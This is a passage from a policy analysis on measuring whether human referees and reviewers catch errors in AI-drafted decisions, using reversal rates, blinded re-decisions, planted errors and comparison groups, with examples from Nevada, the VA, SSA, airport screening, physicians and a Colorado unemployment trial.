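They also describe a tool that the office has since partly replaced with generative AI, including ChatGPT. The older tool required intensive retraining for new types of case. CIPPEC (2026), an Argentine policy institute, considers generative AI more versatile but harder to control for accuracy and consistency. Cohen (2024), in *ChatGPT enters Buenos Aires courts in legal tech push*, reported that the prosecutors had been using ChatGPT since May 2024 to draft preliminary rulings in public employment cases, and had done so in 20 cases. "We have become editors," Corvalán said. Cohen does not report how much they edit, only that the time per draft fell from about an hour to ten minutes.

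### Comparing adjudicators who get similar cases

A referee who changes the outcome of 1% of drafts may be careless or may get easier cases. If a computer assigns cases at random, the second explanation is much less likely, because over a few hundred cases every referee should receive about the same share of wrong drafts. Large differences in how often referees change outcomes must then come mostly from the referees themselves.

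Random assignment also lets the agency use one expensive estimate of the draft error rate, e, for every referee. A sample of 200 blinded re-decisions might include only ten of any one referee's cases, and perhaps one wrong draft among them, which is far too few to estimate that referee's catch rate. But if all referees draw from the same pool, the agency can divide each referee's d by the shared e to get an upper limit on the catch rate. If e is 10%, a referee who changes 1% of outcomes catches at most 10% of the errors. A colleague who changes 8% catches at most 80%, and somebody would have to read her changes to learn whether she resembles Carla or Dan.

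Evidence from Sweden gives reason not to assume that she resembles Carla. The country's employment service uses an algorithm that predicts how likely a jobseeker is to find work and recommends either a support programme or an independent search. Caseworkers can deviate from the recommendation. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so they are assigned to caseworkers almost at random. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025) uses this near-random assignment to compare the caseworkers' choices in 2022 with what would have happened had they followed the algorithm every time.

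One of Rambjer's tests looks at people sent to search for work on their own. If caseworkers are good at identifying who needs no help, many of these people should find jobs. The share who found jobs was 1.3 percentage points lower than she estimates it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure. More frequent deviation from the algorithm was also associated with lower overall employment.

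Rambjer concludes that the caseworkers were partly pursuing goals other than accurate prediction. For instance, they sent more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes, which offset the algorithm's tilt towards immigrants. They also had to record a reason for each deviation, and when the reason was that a jobseeker had good prospects, they did better than chance. A high override rate can reflect disagreement about what the decision is for, and an agency needs the recorded reasons to distinguish this from error.

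Rambjer could check the choices against whether people later found work, but appeals have no comparable outcome to check against. Nothing the packer does next year will show whether her supervisor's text message excused her lateness, so an agency has to fall back on blinded re-decisions.

Comparing referees requires many decisions from each. Suppose two referees each sign 300 decisions, and one changes six outcomes while the other changes 15. Even if both were equally likely to change an outcome, a gap of nine or more would occur about 6% of the time. Among 20 such referees, who form 190 pairs, about 11 pairs would show a gap that large by chance. The agency also has to exclude cases that a supervisor assigned to a particular referee. Rambjer similarly excluded jobseekers who went to local offices, such as those who needed a translator.

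In Nevada, the referee who reviews the draft also ran the hearing, and the tool writes the draft from the transcript. If she asked the packer whether anyone had approved the later start, the text message is in the transcript and the draft will probably mention it. A colleague who never asked may get a worse draft of the same case. Thorough referees could therefore have low outcome-change rates because their questions prevented errors in the drafts, and dividing their rates by the pooled draft error rate would make them look negligent. Before acting on a referee's low ceiling, DETR would have to re-decide a sample of that referee's own cases.

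Even a perfect comparison only ranks referees against each other. If all of them sign whatever the tool produces, their rates will be equally low and nobody will stand out.

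## What later reversals reveal about drafted decisions

If the packer loses before the referee, she can appeal again, and a higher body that did not sign the decision will review it. A later reversal is therefore better evidence of a mistake than anything in the referee's own record. It is also easy to collect, since agencies already track appeals. But most wrong decisions never reach a higher body, and those that do are not representative of the rest.

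### Reversals, remands and corrections before issue

The reversal rate is the share of decisions that a higher body later overturns or sends back. An agency should count these two results separately. In a reversal, the higher body changes the outcome and the packer gets her benefits. In a remand, it returns the case for a new decision, which may come out the same way. Suppose the higher body remands the packer's case because the decision never mentions her text message. The referee reads the message, decides that the supervisor didn't write it, and denies benefits again. The remand shows that the referee signed a decision with inadequate reasons, but not that the agency owed the packer money.

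Colleagues can also correct a decision before it goes out. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes such a check at the US Social Security Administration (SSA). Staff there randomly sample unfinished cases and assess whether the evidence supports the drafted decision. Corrections at this stage are not counted as reversals. If an agency added a check between the referee's signature and the decision's release, reversals could fall even if referees read their drafts no more carefully than before.

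The reversal rate also depends on the denominator. If an office issues 1,000 decisions, parties appeal 100 of them and the higher body reverses three, the office can report a reversal rate of 0.3% of decisions or 3% of appeals.

### From a wrong draft to a recorded reversal

A wrong draft becomes a reversal only if the referee misses the error, a party appeals, and the higher body finds the error under its standard of review (the rule on how far it may second-guess the referee). Let w be the share of signed decisions that are wrong, a the share of those that a party appeals, and h the share of those appeals in which the higher body reverses. Then N decisions produce

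N · w · a · h

reversals of wrong decisions.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 drafts, including 100 that propose the wrong outcome. Referees correct 40 of these in the north office and 70 in the south office. The losing party appeals a tenth of the wrong decisions, and the higher body reverses half of those.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions signed | 60 | 30 |
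| Wrong decisions appealed | 6 | 3 |
| Expected reversals | 3 | 1.5 |

The north office signs twice as many wrong decisions as the south office, but its expected number of reversals is only 1.5 higher. By chance alone, the south office would record at least as many reversals as the north office about a third of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would require about 16,000 decisions from each office.

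A study based on blinded re-decisions would need far fewer cases than one based on reversals, because it would compare error rates of 6% and 3% instead of reversal rates of 0.3% and 0.15%. About 750 cases from each office would be enough if the reviewers made no mistakes. At six hours per case, that is still 4,500 hours of review per office.

Higher bodies also overturn some correct decisions. If parties appeal 5% of the correct decisions, and the higher body wrongly reverses one in 25 of those, each office gets about two more reversals. The expected totals are then 4.9 and 3.4, which are even harder to tell apart.

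The rate also depends on things unrelated to the referees. If a legal aid clinic opened near the south office and doubled the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, that office's expected number of reversals would rise to three, the same as the north office's.

Individual reversals are more useful than the reversal rate. If the higher body was right and the mistake was already in the draft, the referee missed it. Counting these cases gives the agency a minimum number of misses, and it can read each one. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest looking for adjudicators, issues or fact patterns that produce a disproportionate share of appeals and remands. For example, if five reversed decisions all cite the same repealed provision, the tool's legal database probably needs fixing.

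### Who appeals, and when

People tend to appeal the cases they think they can win, which makes appealed decisions look worse than the rest. Others have good cases but don't appeal because they have no lawyer or can't afford to continue. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite a study of veterans' appeals in which unappealed decisions contained errors about as often as decisions in general. An agency therefore can't assume that an unappealed decision was right.

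In some benefit systems only the claimant can appeal, so a higher body hardly ever reviews a wrong award. A referee in such a system who turned every denial into an award would almost never be reversed. Unemployment appeals are less one-sided. In Oregon, for example, the claimant, the employer or the employment department can ask the Employment Appeals Board to review a judge's order.

Employers and workers have the same right to appeal, but they may not use it equally often. A company that contests dozens of claims a year knows the procedure, while a worker may be appealing for the first time, with no income. If employers appeal more readily, wrong awards will be over-represented among the reversals, and a tool that leans towards denial will look more accurate than it is.

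Some people use another route instead of appealing. American veterans, for example, can file a supplemental claim. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports that these claims grew from 50,102 in fiscal year 2019 to 685,669 in 2025, and that about half won at least partial relief. Such a win does not count as a reversal, though many of the earlier decisions may have been right on the evidence available at the time.

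Appeals can also take years, so a reversal in 2028 might concern a draft from a version of the tool that the agency retired in 2026. The latest quarter's reversal rate will look low because most of its appeals are still pending. To compare quarters fairly, an agency has to group cases by the date of the original decision and count only reversals made within the same length of time after that date.

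### Mistakes that a higher body tends to leave alone

A Nevada court can't replace the referee's findings of fact, so the chance of a reversal depends on the kind of mistake. An AI tool may change how common each kind is. A model that searches a legal database might cite the wrong statute less often than a tired referee, but overlook exhibits more often.

In this invented example, parties appeal a tenth of the wrong decisions. The higher body reverses 80% of the appealed decisions with legal errors and 20% of those with factual errors.

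| Per 10,000 decisions | Referees writing alone | Referees with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the law | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong on the facts | 200 | 400 |
| Reversals for legal errors | 16 | 8 |
| Reversals for factual errors | 4 | 8 |
| All reversals | 20 | 16 |

Wrong decisions rise by a quarter, from 400 to 500, while reversals fall by a fifth. An agency that looked only at the last row would conclude that the tool had improved its decisions.

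### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on how well reversals measure quality comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff attorneys there draft decisions for judges to sign, so the judges' task is much like a Nevada referee's, except that humans write the drafts. A veteran who loses can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

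For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5–10% of draft opinions at random for a team of attorneys to check. When the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the opinion before the Board issued it. The Board published the share of sampled cases without errors as its accuracy rate, which was 94% for 2018.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, treated the random selection of decisions for review as a natural experiment covering nearly 600,000 cases. The programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. If the checks had removed errors, the checked decisions should have done better in court than the others.

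Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, gave starker figures in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The court reversed or remanded three quarters of the appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error. Among decisions that both reviewed, the team found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did.

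A 94% accuracy rate and a high remand rate can both be correct. Suppose 60 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and veterans appeal 70, including 55 of the wrong ones. The court would then send back 79% of the appeals, though 94% of all the decisions were right. But selective appeals don't explain remands of decisions that had passed the check, because those decisions should have contained very few errors for veterans to find. A difference in standards doesn't easily explain them either. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, says that the Board's accuracy rate left out errors that could not cause a reversal or remand, so the rate was meant to reflect the court's standards.

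Ho and colleagues think the programme's goals conflicted, because every error the team reported lowered the Board's published score. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and argue that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames had run the Board's quality review office, so he had first-hand knowledge, but the article also promotes a pilot that one of its authors designed there.

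Workload may explain some of what the judges signed. Each had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers that he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years, and that he could either have integrity or keep his job.

In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress by a GAO director, Curda (2023) reports that the Board's attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts sampled under its newer appeal rules in fiscal year 2022, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Judges had already signed these drafts, and the attorneys counted only mistakes that the Board considers "undebatable". The 8.1% error rate is therefore a rough minimum for how often a judge misses a mistake when reviewing a colleague's draft. It includes procedural and customer service errors, so it does not measure how often outcomes were wrong.

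Over three years, two of the most common errors were failing to address an issue (14% of errors) and failing to address an argument for granting the claim (12%). Omitting a text message would be a similar error. Judges can ignore the attorneys' memos, and the Board doesn't track whether judges correct even these known errors before a decision goes out.

The court partly or fully remanded over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. About three quarters of the remand reasons concerned the Board's failure to explain its findings adequately. Outright reversals were rare, according to the Board. Board officials objected that no statute defines an adequate explanation, which gives the court broad discretion to remand cases. They also said that many remands result from mediation, without a judge examining the case. The objection has some force, but in those settlements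 the VA generally acknowledges that it made an error or needs more information.

Remand rates could mislead anyone evaluating AI drafts. If most remands are for thin explanations, a drafting tool could cut the remand rate sharply without making any outcome more accurate, because language models are good at producing long, orderly explanations.

### Defects that nobody appeals

Another part of the VA uses software that can grant survivors' claims for death benefits without human involvement. The software scans the documents in a claim, applies fixed rules, and can grant the claim and write the letter. If the rules don't allow a grant, the claim goes to staff. This system shows how many defects can go unnoticed when the outcome is usually right, but it can't show how well people review drafts, because the software is not a language model and nobody signs its decisions.

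According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the evidence supported most of the roughly 8,100 grants between September 2023 and August 2024, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or their letters had a legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and the notices for at least 7,000 left out favourable findings, such as that the veteran's death was connected to military service. (FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* gives 8,000 for this omission, but that figure also includes missing evidence summaries.) At least 2% of the grants led to improper payments totalling at least $2.7 million.

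Omitting findings matters because written findings bind later decision-makers unless there is strong evidence against them. If the VA reopened a widow's claim, she would want a written finding that her husband's service caused his death. But because she has just won, she has no reason to appeal, so the omission will not appear in any reversal rate.

The VA's own quality checks also missed the incomplete evidence lists, because the checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the software had reached the right result. An analyst had reported the problem in April 2020, but the VA closed the report that month without changing anything. The Inspector General's team found similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

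A Nevada referee could make a comparable mistake by checking that the draft reaches the right outcome, then signing it without reading the findings. If the packer won, she probably wouldn't complain, even if the finding about her supervisor's text message was wrong. The employer might be the only one with a reason to challenge it.

### Software that checks the draft

SSA has tried to catch errors before appeal with a program called Insight. Judges in its disability system usually decide a case first and give instructions to a staff writer, who drafts the decision and returns it to the judge for review. Insight then analyses the draft for about 30 possible quality problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) explains that the program extracts the findings and reasons from the text and compares them with the claimant's data in the case system. If the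 draft cites a rule for older claimants, for example, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth.

A similar program could probably alert the packer's referee to a draft that awards benefits but gives reasons for denying them. It would have more trouble with the text message, because Insight depends on the draft and on structured data such as birth dates, and nobody would normally enter the contents of an exhibit into a data field.

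SSA made Insight available to appeals staff in late 2017 and to hearing offices in late 2018. Its internal studies linked the program to more corrections during drafting and better recognition of problems on appeal, but Glaze and colleagues report that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remand rates have been limited. Their admission is somewhat more credible because one of them, Gerald Ray, had been deputy head of the SSA office that championed the project.

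Remand rates would be an unreliable test of the program because they partly reflect who reviews the decisions. Glaze and colleagues describe SSA charts in which the reasons for remand differ between federal district courts. Judges don't seem to learn much from remands either. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, SSA had found by the early 2000s that the reasons for remand stayed largely the same and that remands had not significantly changed its judges' behaviour.

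If Nevada added a checker like this, the state could record how often referees fix the problems it flags. That would show whether referees respond to warnings, but not whether they would have noticed the problems without them.

### Scoring decisions without waiting for an appeal

American unemployment agencies already have another way to assess their referees' work. The Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011) provides for quarterly evaluations by the states and an annual review of those evaluations. "Lower authority" appeals are first-level appeals like the packer's. According to *Supporting Statement Part B* (2019), the states draw a random sample from all such appeals each quarter, so the sample includes people who gave up after losing as well as people who won.

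An evaluator fills in the *Lower Authority Appeals Quality Review State Evaluation Score Sheet* (2017), which has 31 criteria and a percentage score. Many concern the hearing, such as whether the referee interrupted, asked leading questions or obtained the available evidence. The last eight concern the written decision:

- whether it states the issue;
- whether the evidence supports the findings;
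- the findings of fact themselves;
- whether it includes the necessary conclusions;
- whether the reasoning is logical;
- form and style;
- whether it states the legal effect;
- whether a reader can understand it.

These criteria cover findings and reasons as well as outcomes, so the scoring could catch the kind of defect that the VA's outcome checklist missed. But a drafting tool doesn't affect whether the referee interrupts a witness, and a fluent draft will score well on style and clarity even if a finding is false. An agency using AI drafts therefore shouldn't rely on the overall percentage, and the scores for findings, conclusions and reasoning should be reported separately.

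Evaluators could still miss omissions, since the evidence can support every finding in a draft that leaves out the text message. They would also have to check the exhibits and the hearing recording.

States also score their own decisions, so they have an incentive similar to the one that distorted the veterans' Board's accuracy rate. Federal review of their evaluations should help. An agency could also have evaluators from another state score some of the sample without knowing which decisions began as AI drafts.

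A federal data series, *Lower Authority Appeals Quality Review State Evaluation Score Sheet (ETA-9057)*, gives quarterly information on the quality of states' hearings and decisions. Researchers could use it to compare Nevada before and after the launch of its tool, and with states that have no such tool. But they would need the drafts as well as the final decisions to tell whether a drop in quality came from weaker review or worse drafts.

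### Comparisons that would be informative

An agency could test whether AI drafting leads to more wrong decisions by having a computer randomly assign each appeal to one of two groups before the hearing. Referees would receive an AI draft in one group and write the decision themselves in the other. Every referee should take cases from both groups, and cases in which the referee discards the draft should stay in the AI group.

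If cases are randomly assigned to be decided with or without an AI draft, the two groups should be about equally difficult, and equally likely to be appealed if the decisions were the same. Reversals would still be too rare for a small trial, so quality scores or blinded re-decisions would be better main outcomes, with reversals as a supplement. An agency has to run this trial while some referees still write their own decisions. Comparing this year's AI-drafted decisions with last year's decisions written without AI drafts is weaker, since the law, the caseload and the kinds of dispute may also have changed.

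Even a good result wouldn't prove that referees review their drafts, because a very accurate tool could produce it without any review. The agency would still need to know how often the drafts contain errors and how often referees catch them.

Comparing edited drafts with unedited ones seems to address the review directly, but referees don't choose at random which drafts to edit. They probably edit more in hard cases, which are also more likely to end in reversal. In this invented example, editing is associated with fewer reversals in both easy and hard cases, yet edited drafts look worse overall:

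| | Unedited drafts reversed | Edited drafts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Hard cases | 12 of 200 (6%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All cases | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

An agency can reduce this problem by comparing cases of similar difficulty. It should judge difficulty by facts settled before the draft existed, such as the number of issues, witnesses and exhibits. It should not use the time a referee spends on the draft, because that time is part of the review being assessed. Some differences will remain. For example, a referee may edit a draft because a witness seemed evasive, which no case database records.

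The agency can randomly choose signed decisions for a second check before they go out, as the veterans' Board did, although it can't randomize which drafts a referee will find fault with. If the checked decisions later do better on appeal, the referees were leaving errors that someone else could find. If they do no better, either few errors remained or the second reviewers missed them too, as the Board's reviewers seem to have missed a great many.

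## Testing reviewers with planted errors and comparison groups

The most direct way to test for rubber-stamping is to give adjudicators drafts that contain known errors, because rubber-stamping depends on what an adjudicator would do with a wrong draft. This is also quicker than relying on ordinary records, since the agency chooses which drafts are wrong instead of waiting for the tool to make a mistake and for somebody to notice it.

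Four designs are available, and each estimates something different:

| Design | What the agency compares | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The mistakes it put into drafts and those the adjudicators corrected | The catch rate for that kind of mistake |
| Opposite drafts | Award rates on the same past case when some adjudicators get a draft granting benefits and others get one denying them | How far the draft determines the outcome |
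| Decision recorded first | An adjudicator's outcome before and after she sees the draft | How often she gives up her own view for the draft's |
| Group without drafts | Time and quality with drafts and without them | What the tool and its reviewers achieve together |

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have tested screeners with fake threats for decades. Hardly any passenger carries a gun, so a screener could stop looking properly for months and never miss one. People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Threat image projection (TIP) addresses both problems by adding a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system shows at once whether the item was fake.

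The idea of testing people with planted items is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who was already discussing it for radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), by June 2000 manufacturers were preparing terminals that would log each screener's responses and save them to a Zip disk every three months. The Federal Aviation Administration would use the results to judge security teams. Today, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain.

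In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether the scores are meaningful. They used data on about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. In the first six months, 93 fake images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener.

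The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that becomes k times as long, starting from reliability r:

new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a test 1.71 times as long, or 159 images instead of 93. By the last six months, a screener needed 324 images to reach 0.8, because most screeners scored so high that their scores differed little.

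Given these numbers, an agency can realistically estimate a catch rate for its referees as a group, but seldom for an individual referee. If a referee signs 600 decisions a year and the agency plants errors in 2.9% of her drafts, the rate at that airport, she would see about 17 planted errors a year and need almost six years to reach 100.

Buser and colleagues also compared the TIP scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items, and a TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of success. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake images than of the real items. If the same is true of drafts, planted errors would be useful for comparing years but would overstate how many real mistakes referees catch. An agency could check this by comparing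 the catch rate for planted errors with one from blinded re-decisions.

### Errors that look planted

Some fake threats are easy to find because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images to which software had added a threat. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag. The researchers worried that screeners might learn to look for badly inserted pictures instead of weapons.

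Referees could learn the same trick. If a member of staff types a false sentence into the model's draft, its style may give it away. An absurd error, such as a statute from another state, is realistic enough to show whether the referee read that paragraph, but it can't show whether she compared the findings with the exhibits. (Axon's Draft One can insert deliberate errors into police reports, too.)

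The tool's own past mistakes are a better source of planted errors. DETR could reuse the faulty drafts from its tests on old appeals. It could also create a realistic omission by removing the packer's text message from the case material, running the tool, and putting the message back before the referee gets the file. Without the message, the model would write fluent reasons that fit the incomplete findings, as it would if it had overlooked the message.

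Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors. At the airport in the Buser study, hit rates rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of threats that represents the items screeners are supposed to find. An agency applying this advice would plant each kind of mistake about as often as the AI tool makes it.

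### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose an agency plants 60 errors and its referees correct 45. The estimated catch rate is 75%, but another 60 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n trials, with z = 1.96:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ] ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.75 and n = 60, this is (0.782 ± 0.114) / 1.064, or roughly 63% to 84%. The agency can be fairly confident that its referees catch more than half of such errors, but it can't tell whether they miss a sixth or more than a third. If they caught 39 of 60 the following year, the drop could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take nearly 300 planted errors. For a single referee who caught 9 of 12, which is also 75%, the interval runs from 47% to 91%.

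Even 63% to 84% is too narrow if the 60 errors were split among only a few referees. The formula treats each error as an independent trial, but a careless referee will miss several. If six referees each get ten errors, and the correlation between two results from the same referee is 0.1, the 60 errors provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 58% to 87%.

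The 75% can also combine very different abilities:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statute | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Missing exhibit | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| Both | 60 | 45 | 75% |

If four out of five of the tool's real mistakes are missing exhibits and the rest are wrong statutes, the catch rate weighted to match them is 0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 93%, or about 64%. An agency could raise its published catch rate to 90% just by planting more wrong statutes.

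The agency also has to include drafts that it knows are correct. Otherwise, a referee who distrusts the tool and reverses everything will score 100%. The airport study had this gap, because the system didn't record false alarms in a usable form. With correct drafts in the test, the agency can estimate f, the share of correct drafts that referees wrongly change, as well as the catch rate s. If it also knows the draft error rate e, it can calculate how many wrong decisions go out:

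wrong decisions = e·(1 − s) + (1 − e)·f

If 10% of drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 75% of those but introduce errors into 2% of the correct drafts, then 4.3% of final decisions will be wrong. Missed errors account for 2.5 percentage points and mistaken corrections for 1.8, or about 42% of the total.

### Twenty physicians and four flawed drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a planted-error experiment on doctors who review AI-drafted messages to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies were flawed, and the physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

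Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the flaws. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician dealt with all four. On average they missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, so the catch rate was about a third. (The published details don't fit together exactly. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians flagged the child's condition. If the other 15 missed it and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, the average would be at least 67.5%. The difference is too small to matter.)

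For each of the four flawed drafts, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error, while 35% to 45% sent the draft without any edits. So at least a fifth of the physicians edited each draft but left the error in. An audit that counted edited drafts as reviewed would have passed these drafts. Asking the physicians for their opinion of the AI would not have helped much either, as 90% said they trusted its performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

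The experiment is small, and four errors can't represent everything a model gets wrong. It also had no group of physicians who wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the child's condition without a draft, though physicians writing their own replies have no draft to reassure them. The result is still hard to dismiss, because more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed. Physicians using a good tool would see errors far less often, and the airport research suggests that people do worse when errors are rare.

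The missed diagnosis is the closest parallel to the referee's situation in the packer's case, because the signs were in the message and the draft gave a plausible but wrong explanation of them. But the referee has an advantage over these physicians because she held the hearing, while they had never met the fictitious patients they were answering.

### Giving the same case two opposite drafts

To use planted errors, the agency has to know that the altered draft is wrong, and in hard cases it may not. It can instead take a closed case, have the tool write one draft that grants benefits and another that denies them, and randomly assign each referee one of the two. Both groups get the same exhibits and hearing recording.

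Suppose referees complete 200 reviews with each version. They award benefits in 130 of the reviews that start from a draft grant (65%) and in 70 of those that start from a draft denial (35%). The files were the same, so the 30-point gap comes from the drafts, give or take about nine points for chance. If no referee reacts against a draft, the gap is the share of reviews in which the outcome depended on the draft. Referees would have awarded benefits with either draft in another 35% of reviews and denied them with either draft in the remaining 35%.

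If referees sign every draft unread, the award rate will be 100 points higher among those given the grant draft than among those given the denial draft. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because careful referees produce it, but so do referees who flip a coin or turn every denial into an award. To tell them apart, the agency needs at least some cases with a known answer. If the right answer is an award, the award rate among referees given the denial draft is the catch rate, and the denial rate among those given the grant draft is the share of correct drafts they wrongly reversed.

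The agency should also report clear and close cases separately. Where the evidence is balanced and the law allows either result, a referee who adopts the draft's answer hasn't made a mistake, though the parties may dislike learning that the software determined the outcome. In a clear case the gap should be close to zero, but it is hard to write the wrong draft fairly. A denial in the packer's case will look weak if it discusses her text message and strong if it leaves the message out, so the gap will partly depend on which version the agency uses.

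### Writing down an answer before seeing the draft

An agency can also require the referee to record her outcome and main findings after the hearing, before the system releases the draft. Like Sir Colin Birss, she would then know her answer before reading the software's, and the agency would have a record of it.

In an invented example, a group of referees records outcomes in 500 cases and then reads the drafts. They agree with the draft in 440 cases and disagree in 60. In 36 of those 60, the referee drops her own answer and signs the draft's. That looks like deference, but the draft may have reminded her of evidence she had forgotten. Blinded reviewers then decide the 60 disputed cases afresh:

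| | Cases | Referee switches to the draft's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The draft was right | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| The draft was wrong | 20 | 6 (30%) |

These referees are fairly good at knowing when to defer to the draft. They gain 30 correct decisions and lose six. If the second percentage were as high as the first, they would be following the draft regardless of whether it was right.

The 440 agreements also become more informative. When a referee sees only the draft and signs it, her agreement could mean anything, but if she reached the same outcome beforehand, she at least didn't get it from the tool. (Both could still be wrong for the same reason, for instance if neither took account of an exhibit.)

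However, writing down an answer first changes the behaviour the agency wants to measure. A referee who has committed to an answer will read the draft more critically, and may defend her answer out of pride. The agency can estimate this effect by requiring the record in a random half of cases. If referees depart from the draft's outcome in 9% of the cases with a prior record and 2% of those without, seeing the draft first is probably suppressing disagreement. The agency might then want to make the requirement permanent. It would take a few minutes per case, and a referee in a hurry could enter "deny" every time without thinking, but a long run of identical entries would be easy to spot.

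### The Colorado trial

Colorado has run the most thorough published experiment on AI drafts in unemployment insurance, and it used a comparison group that worked without them. The drafts were lists of fact-finding questions, not rulings. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator at the state's labour department sends one or both of them questions before deciding the claim. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that suggests topics to ask about and then drafts the questions. (One of the researchers is Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in the state.)

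Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Adjudicators alternated weekly between working with and without the tool, so the researchers could compare each adjudicator's work under both conditions as well as compare adjudicators with one another. They produced 788 sets of questions rather than 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through. Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 side-by-side comparisons without knowing who or what had written the questions.

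The tool made little difference on average. Adjudicators were four seconds faster with it (p = 0.8) and asked slightly more questions (4.3 compared with 3.8). The raters had no significant preference between aided and unaided work (p = 0.37). All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time.

If the department had compared its aided adjudicators only with past practice, it would have credited the software with an improvement that people made without it. The raters also saw the questions the department had really sent when it handled these claims. They preferred the model's unedited questions in 54% of 90 comparisons and the historical ones in 31%. Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical questions, but the p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The raters also preferred questions from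 adjudicators who worked without the tool to the historical ones, by 56% to 26% (p = 0.001).

Magesh and colleagues offer several explanations for the improvement. The department chose the participants, who may have been better than average. They had no backlog to clear and saw the claim on a more convenient screen. They may also have taken more care because they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

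Adjudicators in the trial used 22% of the drafts unchanged. They wrote something with little resemblance to the draft in only 1% of cases, as measured by the short sequences that the two texts shared. Edit rates alone don't show whether edits are improvements or just rephrasing, but blinded raters strongly preferred the edited questions to the model's own (p < 0.001, 202 comparisons), so the edits were improvements.

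The unaided group supports the same conclusion. Raters preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote alone to those the model wrote alone. If adjudicators had sent out the model's drafts unchanged, the aided questions should have done worse than the unaided ones. The two did about equally well, so adjudicators had apparently improved the model's drafts by editing them, which also helps explain why they saved no time.

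Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance. That fairly describes the average, but the raters compared whole questionnaires and did not count errors, so the trial has no catch rate. Some of the 22% of drafts left untouched may have been poor. The data could probably help settle this, because two colleagues wrote questions for the same claims without the tool. If raters liked the untouched drafts as much as the colleagues' versions, the adjudicators were right to leave them alone.

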